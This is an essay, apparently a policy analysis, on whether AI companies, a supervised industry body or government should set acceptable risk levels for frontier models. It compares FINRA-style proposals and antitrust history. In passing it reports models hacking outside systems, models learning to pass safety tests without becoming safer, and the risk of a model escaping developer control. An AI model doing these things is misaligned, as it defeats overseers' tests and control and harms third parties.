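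The Frontier Model Forum does not set a common level either. It compares its members' methods and tries to make them more consistent, but it doesn't approve or refuse models. Its membership also differs from the Accord's signatories. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign, while xAI and Nvidia signed but were not among the members whose policies the Forum listed in 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum found that its members broadly agreed on which dangers to cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems acting on their own in harmful ways. They also had similar capability thresholds. Their policies were much less precise about how to decide whether safeguards are good enough to proceed once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate"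 it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. Two companies could honestly apply any one of these phrases to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

### What companies know

Trump defended self-policing partly by arguing that the models are "very complex" and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. This argument has considerable merit. A developer can test a model before anyone outside has seen it, with the safeguards on or off, and can study how millions of people use it after release. It also knows which safeguards its engineers tried and abandoned. A rule written without that knowledge might require a useless test or forbid a harmless feature.

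OpenAI's own testing found the problem that led it not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision announced the day before the Accord. An outside authority with less access might have missed the problem.

This is a strong argument for giving companies a large role in measuring risk and designing safeguards. When the question is how much risk is acceptable, though, a company is like a surgeon, who knows the odds of an operation but leaves the decision to the patient. A company knows what its customers will pay, but it has no other special knowledge of how people weigh their safety against what a model can do for them.

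Even on measurement, companies lack some of the relevant knowledge. OpenAI made this point in its June 2026 proposal for federal rules, *A blueprint for a federal framework*. Washington was then looking for an approach to frontier AI, as Khan recounted in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The company wrote that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. It also wanted choices about governing the technology to go through "democratic processes".

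A company's managers may also not act on what its staff know. On the day of the Accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that, according to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, which then took place without appropriate security checks. If that account is right, the company had the relevant expertise, but its managers overrode it.

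### How fast rules can change

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, explained Congress's inaction on AI by saying that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the work of a House task force, which had earlier published principles and ideas for legislation. A law that names a particular test could easily become obsolete too. Developers might find a better test, or models might learn to pass the old one without becoming safer. Congress would then have to vote again to change the law, whereas a company can change its own policy much faster.

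The Accord's timetable partly supports this argument. If the companies keep to it, they will have minimum standards in place about four months after signing. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, and Congress may never pass it.

But a level of risk goes out of date much more slowly than a test does. British nuclear inspectors still use a framework that builds on guidance from 1988, although both the reactors and the methods for analysing them have changed since then. A limit on the yearly chance that an AI model helps somebody kill a thousand people would apply equally to models from 2026 and 2030. Lawmakers could set such a limit, or tell an agency to set it, and leave the tests to people who can revise them quickly.

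Public authorities can also move fast. In August 2026, the government and leading AI companies left a single White House meeting with a new voluntary framework for frontier models, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The drawback, as the title suggests, was secrecy. The main reason to prefer a public authority is that it can answer to the people at risk, and it can't do that well if they can't read its rules. An agency could instead publish an emergency rule that lapses after a few months unless the agency hears objections and renews it. This would be slower than a company, which can act in an afternoon, but far quicker than passing a new law.

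Johnson also complained that consensus in Congress was "elusive". This is a separate problem from slowness, and self-regulation does not obviously solve it, because the six companies disagree about how dangerous AI is. They could all sign the Accord partly because it leaves out the level of risk, which they would have found hardest to agree on.

### Whether companies keep their own rules

A company that writes a rule understands its purpose and can fit it to the way its engineers work. Its leaders have also publicly endorsed the rule. When outsiders write the rules, companies more often look for the easiest way to comply. The signatories promised to carry out the four layers whether or not the law requires them, and their agreement covers several fierce competitors at once. A government proposal might take years to have any effect if the same companies fought it in court.

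The weakness of this argument is that companies find lenient rules easiest to follow. If a company promises to block 90 per cent of dangerous requests because its filter already does so, it will comply perfectly without making anyone safer. A high rate of compliance is useful only if the rule is strict enough, so it doesn't settle what the level should be.

Companies can also write themselves a way out. The policies that the Frontier Model Forum described in 2025 contained several provisions that depended on competitors:

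- Google said its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".
- OpenAI could adjust its required safeguards if another company released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than its competitors.
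- Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It promised to stay more cautious than that competitor and to argue for regulation.

These provisions are understandable, since a company that holds back alone loses customers to its rivals. But they let the least careful competitor influence what everyone else treats as acceptable, which is a poor way to decide how much danger the public should face.

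The Forum acknowledges a related difficulty in choosing a baseline. A fixed historical standard may hold back a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards. If companies look at marginal risk instead, many small increases can add up to a large one, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten models in a row each raised the risk by 10 per cent, it would end up about 2.6 times as high as it started, even though every company had followed a rule against adding more than 10 per cent.

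The need to earn trust would give companies a reason to choose a strict level. "Safety is how trust is earned," Huang said at the White House, and Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence in the technology. The less a company expects to lose from an accident, the weaker this reason is. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected that the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions by AI developers, and called for legal liability and regulation.

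### Turning a level of risk into a test

The best defence of industry control is that nobody outside the companies can yet turn a level of risk into a requirement that an engineer can test. Accident records are scarce, and AI has a wide range of uses. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that many abilities useful in medicine are useful for weapons, and that much of the danger comes from people deliberately trying to cause harm. Numerical estimates of AI risk, where they exist, often come from asking experts.

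A simplified example, with invented figures, shows the difficulty. Suppose Congress decided that the chance of a model enabling a biological attack must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Analysts think that 20 groups a year will try to use the model for this purpose, and that 1 in 20 of them has everything it needs except the help the model could give. That leaves one group a year. They also think that a group with the model's help would succeed 1 time in 100. If the safeguards fail against a fraction f of these groups, the yearly risk is roughly:

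20 × 1/20 × f × 1/100 = f/100

Keeping the risk below 1 in 10,000 means the safeguards can fail at most 1 time in 100. A company could test whether its safeguards meet that requirement by paying experts to try to break through them.

But two of the analysts' figures are little more than guesses: the 1 in 20 groups that lack only the model's help, and the 1 in 100 chance that such a group succeeds once it has that help. If each figure is three times as high, the safeguards can be allowed to fail only 1 time in 900. If each is a third as high, they can be allowed to fail 9 times in 100. The same public limit could therefore lead to a requirement that no current safeguard can meet or one that a company can meet easily. Defenders of industry control can reasonably argue that a legislature's number would achieve little until someone can properly translate it into a requirement for safeguards,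 and that the companies are closest to being able to do so.

Companies cannot yet set the level properly either. Their engineers can measure how often safeguards fail against the attacks they try, but they have to guess the other two numbers. When a company decides that a failure rate of 1 in 100 is good enough, it is usually making a choice about other people's safety under great uncertainty rather than deriving the figure from a level of risk. Governments face the same uncertainty, which is a reason to be cautious about any number but not a reason to prefer either of them to choose it.

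The case for industry is stronger for writing the tests than for setting the level. If a public authority published a limit today and let companies interpret it, the companies would be making most of the decision, because their interpretation could change the requirement by a factor of 80. The authority could avoid this by reviewing the range of plausible guesses, choosing the permitted failure rate directly, and asking companies to propose ways to measure it. Similarly, the FAA sets the permitted probability of a catastrophic failure and accepts assessment methods from an engineering association. For AI, the authority would need staff who could tell a good test from one that merely suits the companies, and it would sometimes have to hire them away from those companies.

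The Forum itself doesn't claim that its members should choose the level. It says that developers can be open about their thresholds and how they reach decisions, but that "the ultimate determination of acceptable risk-benefit tradeoffs requires inclusive public discourse" and suitable governance structures.

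## The case for an industry body under government supervision

A compromise between public and industry control would let companies write the rules and give a government agency the power to change them. US finance already works this way. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms, regulates those firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2026, several people proposed a body like FINRA for frontier AI, including the head of Google DeepMind and, reportedly, the US Treasury Secretary.

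An industry body under government supervision draws on the best argument from each side. Companies have engineers who can write good tests, and a government agency has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should accept. But the agency has to be able to change rules it considers too lax. If it only receives reports, the companies still decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How FINRA works

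FINRA's legal basis dates to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves while the SEC held powers in reserve. According to the Cato Institute, William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to trading outside the exchanges and led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the industry's rules.

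FINRA is a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware, as Morgan (2026) notes in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*. In practice, a brokerage firm has to join if it wants to trade securities for the public. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts its membership at more than 3,000 firms. Their fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

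The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's board to be independent of the industry. The board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to a later essay by the same author, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). An independent governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent one.

FINRA needs the SEC's approval to change a rule substantially, which requires a period of public comment and often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative, though it rarely does.

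FINRA inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Critics say that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay one occasionally "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) also describes a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label a risky firm "restricted" as a warning to investors. FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, but SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, based on public records such as customer complaints. SLCG has some interest in finding fault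 because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, but anyone can check the records it used.

FINRA has sometimes made reforms after failures. After Bernard Madoff's fraud, it set up a whistleblower office where brokerage staff can report crimes, though this doesn't address the complaint about small fines. The SEC has forced other changes. After a 1994 scandal over Nasdaq dealers who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide, the SEC required more varied boards, with seats for the public. Thomas adds that when the SEC has compared self-regulation with the alternatives, it has consistently found that the expertise, flexibility and low cost of self-regulation outweigh the danger of capture.

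Harm is easier for FINRA to detect than it would be for an AI regulator. A dishonest broker mostly harms customers, who notice that their money is gone and complain, and SLCG could count those complaints. The people harmed by an AI-assisted attack would mostly not be the developer's customers. There may be no complaints until a disaster happens, so an AI regulator that was too lenient could look successful for years.

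### The AI proposals of 2026

In April, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published the year's first detailed proposal in the legal publication *Lawfare*. Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organisation. Thomas thought the Frontier Model Forum could become that organisation, because most leading developers already belonged to it. The Forum lacked legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, which are the main things that make FINRA a regulator.

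In one of the essay's examples, a new model scores above a set level on the Forum's test of biological risk. The developer then has to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, it must add safeguards or withhold the model. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum does nothing, the agency can go to court. Because the rules would bind every frontier developer, none would lose customers by testing carefully.

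In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI rules. Google's proposed an industry body called "FARO", with the same structure as FINRA. The body would write the standards, including the level a model must meet, and a federal agency could overrule it. Google also wanted the rules to cover foreign models. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and recognise approvals from the others. Thomas complained in July that the proposals had said little about the institutional details, especially who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

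By then, the companies had a practical reason to want a regulator. In June, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A body with published rules would at least have been more predictable.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a plan on 14 July for a new standards body. It would write the tests, decide which models counted as "frontier" and test them, working with government laboratories on national security. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition for distributing any model in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea,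 and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation.

In the voluntary phase, each company would still decide how much risk to accept, because it could release a model even if it disliked the test result. In the compulsory phase, the body's pass mark would set the limit. Somebody would have to judge when the tests were good enough to become compulsory, and companies that found them inconvenient could delay the change by continuing to find faults. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who leads the safety organisation LawZero, understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to the compulsory phase, Kahn reports. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

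Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. The report, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. It was unclear how the government would fund the regulator, what tests the regulator would use and what the SEC would do.

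Bloomberg's sources said that AI companies and Wall Street firms would both have a larger role in setting the standards. Banks worry about attackers who use AI, so including them would give some potential victims a say. By the earlier calculation, the body's members would then bear a larger share of the harm and want a stricter limit. But banks would represent their own interests, and hospitals and water companies have different weaknesses. Patients could not count on a bank to argue for them.

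At the end of July, Thomas published a more detailed design that differed from the April one in several ways:

- Companies would together elect the industry members of the board, so that no single firm had a guaranteed seat. Independent members would outnumber them by two or three.
- The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by law. They would pass it on to everyone who uses AI, which would reduce any one developer's influence over the budget.
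- The supervising agency, and not the industry body, would decide which developers had to join. Thomas would start with anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level that only a handful of models had reached.

The changes to the board and the funding each have a weakness. A new independent member would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the existing independent members. Thomas wants this so that companies respect the people who oversee them, but it gives the industry a veto over the people who are supposed to outvote it. Google and Microsoft would pay part of the computing charge, and they develop AI models as well as selling computing power.

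### The body that three companies are planning

The White House plan stalled over the summer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

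Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already been meeting regularly as a working group since July, according to *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), in The Straits Times.

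Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* added that the companies were going ahead "without government oversight". They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The body does not appear to have launched by early December, and press accounts of the plan do not give its legal form.

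SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have made. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

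The group had also discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. 李 reports that nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list. Respected leaders might well make SAFA stricter than its founders would like. But they would be in a weak position in a dispute if the companies could replace them, cut the budget or leave.

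Membership was undecided too. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, although SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading US developers of forming a "cartel".

SAFA's founders have modeled it on FINRA, but their plan leaves out FINRA's compulsory membership and supervision by the SEC. SAFA would be a joint standards body, although its name suggests a regulator. The companies reportedly wanted federal oversight at first, so the government seems partly responsible for its absence. Five days after The Information's report, all three companies signed the White House Accord, which also has no government supervisor.

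| Proposal | Who would choose the level | Who would pay | Who would sit on the board | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Industry body, with agency approval | AI companies | One member per company, plus independents whom the agency approves | Supervising agency, then courts |
| Google, June, if it follows FINRA closely | Industry body, with agency approval | Industry | Independent majority | Supervising agency |
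| Hassabis, July | Each company at first, later the standards body | Mostly industry | Independent experts and open-source developers, presumably with AI companies | Federal government, by unspecified means |
| White House plan, July | New regulator, with AI and finance companies taking part | Unclear | Not reported | SEC, with unclear powers |
| Thomas, late July | Industry body, with agency approval | Sellers of computing power | Independent majority, plus members whom companies elect | Supervising agency, then courts |
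| SAFA, September | SAFA, as far as companies accept its standards | Not reported | Undecided | No government body |

### What a supervisor has to be able to do

In the earlier invented figures, society did best with an accident probability of 1 in 10,000, which gave a total expected cost of $20 million. An industry body would pick 1 in 1,000, which would raise that cost to $101 million. Without a common rule, a company that feared its rivals would pick 1 in 500, which would raise it to $200.5 million.

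A supervisor that only receives reports does not change these choices. The industry body still picks 1 in 1,000 and reports it accurately. Publicity might embarrass the body into doing better, but its members' incentives stay the same.

A power to approve or reject rules may achieve little. If the supervisor rejects a proposed risk limit of 1 in 1,000, no rule applies and companies go back to a risk of 1 in 500. Unless the supervisor can hold out for a better offer, it does less harm by approving the lax rule, and the industry body knows this when it makes the proposal.

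A supervisor that can write its own rule is in a much stronger position. Rewriting takes work and may end in court, so suppose the supervisor does it only when the industry's rule would cost society over $5 million more than the best one. The body then proposes 1 in 5,000, the laxest level the supervisor will accept, at a total cost of $25 million. The supervisor's power to rewrite the rule removes about 94 per cent of the avoidable cost without being used.

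The SEC may be reluctant to edit FINRA's rules because FINRA proposes rules that the SEC can accept, or because the SEC is too timid to intervene. The lack of edits therefore doesn't prove that the power to edit them is useless or that the system works.

The US electricity grid has a weaker version. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the industry's reliability body to propose a standard on a particular matter, but it cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. For AI, Thomas would combine this with the SEC's power, so that the supervisor could demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the industry body's proposal was inadequate.

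The power also has to cover tests. Under Thomas's April proposal, updates to a test could take effect immediately, and the agency would have a limited time to suspend them. That is sensible when models change every few weeks. But suppose the rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60 per cent on a test of biological knowledge, and the industry body replaces the test with a harder one. A model that would have scored 65 per cent on the old test might score 50 on the new one and escape the safeguards. The industry would then have raised the level of risk it accepts without changing the threshold.

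A supervisor that can tighten a limit can usually loosen it too. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervising agency would be under political control. An administration worried about falling behind China might want a laxer limit than the companies do. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons and take public comments, and would let courts review its decisions. Congress could also set a maximum level of risk in law and allow the supervisor only to lower it.

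A supervisor's legal power is of little use without staff who understand the models. The SEC has long supervised self-regulators, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI has more of this expertise but has been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic.

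### Objections and replies

Many critics reject self-regulation of any kind. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution stresses that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that self-regulation would necessarily create conflicts of interest. This counts heavily against SAFA, which would have no outside authority over it. Supporters of a supervised body largely agree, and the title of Thomas's April piece begins "AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves".

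Supervision does not guarantee strictness, as the complaints about FINRA's fines show. If a fine costs less than obeying the rule, a company can treat it as a fee. The body Thomas proposes could also suspend a model or, in extreme cases, put a developer out of business. Those penalties would be much harder for a company to ignore, but also harder for a regulator to impose, particularly on one of perhaps a dozen members that fund it.

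In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body that industry pays for. They compare it with credit rating agencies, which take money from the companies whose bonds they grade and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of independent board members may not be enough, because those members can gradually acquire their own conflicts of interest.

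The comparison with rating agencies is limited because a company that dislikes one agency's rating can take its business to another, which gives agencies a reason to be generous. FINRA's members have no alternative body to join, and neither would the members of a compulsory AI body, though members of a voluntary one could leave.

Nguyen and colleagues want the work of defining "safe" and "tested" to be funded only from outside the industry. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. Companies would have to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Allied governments would have reserved seats.

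This addresses the conflict of interest better than adjusting the number of seats, because the companies would no longer fund the decision about how much risk is acceptable. It leaves open who would pay instead. Thomas prefers industry money because funding from Congress is unstable and a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. But setting an acceptable level of risk takes far fewer engineers than testing every model, so public money could plausibly pay for it.

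Strict standards might also win trust abroad by themselves. Kahn points out that many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's judgement of new medicines. But the FDA is a government agency, so this example is better evidence for strict standards than for industry control.

The Cato Institute argues that Congress cannot simply copy FINRA for AI. The SEC at first held its powers in reserve, but it ended up closely controlling the private bodies it supervised. Government control of an AI body would probably tighten in the same way, because blocking a model could cost a company billions of dollars. Loose supervision would let a private body exercise public power without answering to the public, while close supervision would require approvals and appeals that bring back the delays self-regulation was meant to avoid.

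Cato would have Congress charter several specialised bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Evaluators would compete to develop better tests. Although Cato is a libertarian think tank, it would have CAISI, a government body, define the capability thresholds and set a minimum standard for all of them. A federal agency would make any decision to punish a company or block a model, or review it before it took effect.

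Competition could recreate the rating agencies' problem, since companies would look for the most lenient evaluator. Cato acknowledges this danger and relies on the federal minimum to contain it. Splitting the work by type of harm is also awkward for general-purpose models. A single model may help with both hacking and biology, and no existing agency is an obvious choice to handle the risk that a model escapes its developers' control.

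A supporter of supervised self-regulation can accept much of Cato's history. If the public is meant to set the level, growing federal control is not obviously a failure. Thomas also doubts that Congress would give an ordinary agency the high salaries, industry funding and fast procedures it has repeatedly given self-regulatory bodies. An agency could watch a dozen AI companies more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers.

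The Washington Legal Foundation, which brings and supports lawsuits against regulation, thinks FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution requires people who exercise real executive power to take office through a process such as nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. Morgan, a lawyer at the foundation, argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without being appointed this way. The foundation made the same argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

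Courts have allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry if public officials keep the final authority. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Designers of an AI body could limit it to proposing rules and running tests, and leave penalties to presidential appointees. That would serve the public's interest in controlling the level of risk, and would probably make the body less vulnerable to legal challenge.

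Thomas wants a board that the president cannot dismiss, so that AI rules don't change with each election. Morgan objects to that independence on constitutional grounds, but giving it up would remove one of the design's main attractions for Thomas. SAFA avoids the constitutional problem because it would have no legal power over anyone, so it also could not stop a company that decided to accept more risk.

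## The case that industry standards mainly harm smaller rivals

An industry body may also set standards that are too strict. Large companies can afford requirements that would ruin a small competitor, so they may profit from a costly rule even if it makes nobody safer. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. People who take this view worry more about higher prices, less choice and a few companies controlling an important technology than about accidents.

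### How a testing cost can remove a competitor

Suppose a standard requires every AI developer to spend $40 million a year on safety tests. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but 20 per cent for one that takes in $200 million. If the smaller company had been making a profit of $20 million a year, it would now lose $20 million a year and close.

Suppose a safety-testing rule costs a large company $40 million and leads half of a smaller rival's customers to switch to the large company. If those customers spend $100 million a year and the large company can serve them for $40 million, it gains $60 million from a rule that cost it $40 million, even if the tests never find a fault.

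This works because the tests cost both companies the same amount. If they cost 0.2 per cent of revenue instead, the small company would pay $400,000 and stay in business. Much of the cost of testing a frontier model is probably fixed, since checking whether it can help somebody build a weapon takes about the same work whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A rule can avoid the problem by exempting small developers, as Thomas's high computing threshold would.

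### Why a profession may set its standard too high

In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland studied markets in which buyers cannot judge quality. Patients who cannot tell good doctors from bad ones pay them all about the same fee. The best doctors leave because they can earn more elsewhere, so average quality falls. A minimum standard can help by keeping out the worst doctors, and Leland identified the kinds of market in which it would. But he found that a profession setting its own standard is likely to set it too high.

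A higher standard reduces the number of sellers, which raises prices. In an invented example, a town has 10 electricians who each do one job a day for $100 and could earn $60 at other work. A harder exam would exclude four of them. Each daily job lost raises the price by $20, so losing four adds $80. Customers will pay another $10 because the remaining electricians do better work on average, which brings the price to $190.

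| Group | Daily gain or loss from the harder exam |
|---|---|
| Six electricians who pass | +$540 |
| Four electricians who fail | −$160 |
| Customers | −$640 |
| Town as a whole | −$260 |

The exam would benefit the town only if the better work were worth at least $53 a job. The six electricians who pass gain from it no matter how little quality improves, so if they control the exam, they will want the harder version.

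This outcome is likely but not certain. A professional group in Leland's model may also set the standard too low, according to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Metzger agreed with Leland that a minimum standard may or may not benefit society, but found that some of Leland's other conclusions fail under different assumptions about suppliers' costs.

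Leland's argument applies only partly to AI. Customers pay more for good electrical work, which gives electricians some reason to care about quality. An AI developer can charge little extra for protecting people who are not its customers. An AI industry body therefore has the same reason as electricians to keep competitors out, but a much weaker reason to protect the people at risk.

Leland thought certification would probably work better than licensing. With certification, buyers can see which sellers meet a standard and are still free to choose one that doesn't. That is reasonable when buyers risk only their own money or health, but a company that chooses a cheap uncertified AI model may be putting strangers at risk.

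### Two safety codes before the Supreme Court

The U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, to prevent an explosion. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. A newer company, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

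Forty-six states had adopted the boiler safety code published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who replied that a delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level.

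That reasoning was wrong, because a device placed high enough on the boiler could wait and still cut off the fuel in time. But an ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME acknowledged that the code did not forbid time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested, and customers stayed wary. ASME later investigated without discovering James's part in the original letter, and concluded that all its officials had behaved properly. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

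The Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although ASME was a nonprofit body and Hardin had not been acting for its benefit. Justice Blackmun wrote that such an organisation "can be rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity", and that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such activity. In dissent, Justice Powell noted that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and feared that one fraudulent answer could now cripple a useful organisation. The Court did not decide whether ASME would be liable if a committee interpreted a code in good faith and on reasonable safety grounds.

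An unfavourable interpretation of the boiler code harmed Hydrolevel, even though the code itself did not change. An AI standards body could similarly publish a fair standard and still favour its founders when it decides whether an unfamiliar safeguard meets the standard.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel companies targeted the text of an electrical code. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the code, and many state and local governments adopt it as law. The code permitted steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, and a manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the association to permit plastic too. One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting.

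A proposal to allow plastic conduit failed after Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, and others in the steel business recruited new members solely to vote against it. A jury found that Allied Tube had unreasonably restrained trade and, as Judge Lumbard noted in the appeals court, awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

Allied Tube argued that it was in effect lobbying the government, which US companies may do together without breaking antitrust law. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because the association was private and its members had economic reasons to restrain competition. Allied Tube had literally followed the association's rules, but this did not protect it, since those rules did not stop members with a stake in the result from biasing it.

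These cases show that companies have used safety codes against competitors, but not how often it happens. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends the usual practice of letting interested people sit on committees as ethical and valuable to society, provided the committee is balanced and its members disclose their interests and act in good faith. The fire association's members included firefighters, insurers and labour, but that variety didn't help when one side could bring in enough new voters to win.

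### The AI dispute of 2026

On 12 September 2026, in his first essay on pacing AI development, Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver" of antitrust law so that AI companies could discuss safety together. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported the essay the same day.

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has repeatedly dismissed the push for AI regulation as "regulatory capture". He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley point out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought that Amodei was sincere but that the proposals would also be good for his business.

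A slowdown would protect the four leading companies only if it applied to everyone or came with conditions that smaller companies couldn't afford to meet. If only the four slowed down, smaller companies would catch up. Sacks's charge is therefore stronger against a compulsory standard than against a private promise to go slower. President Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would drive the companies asking for it "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

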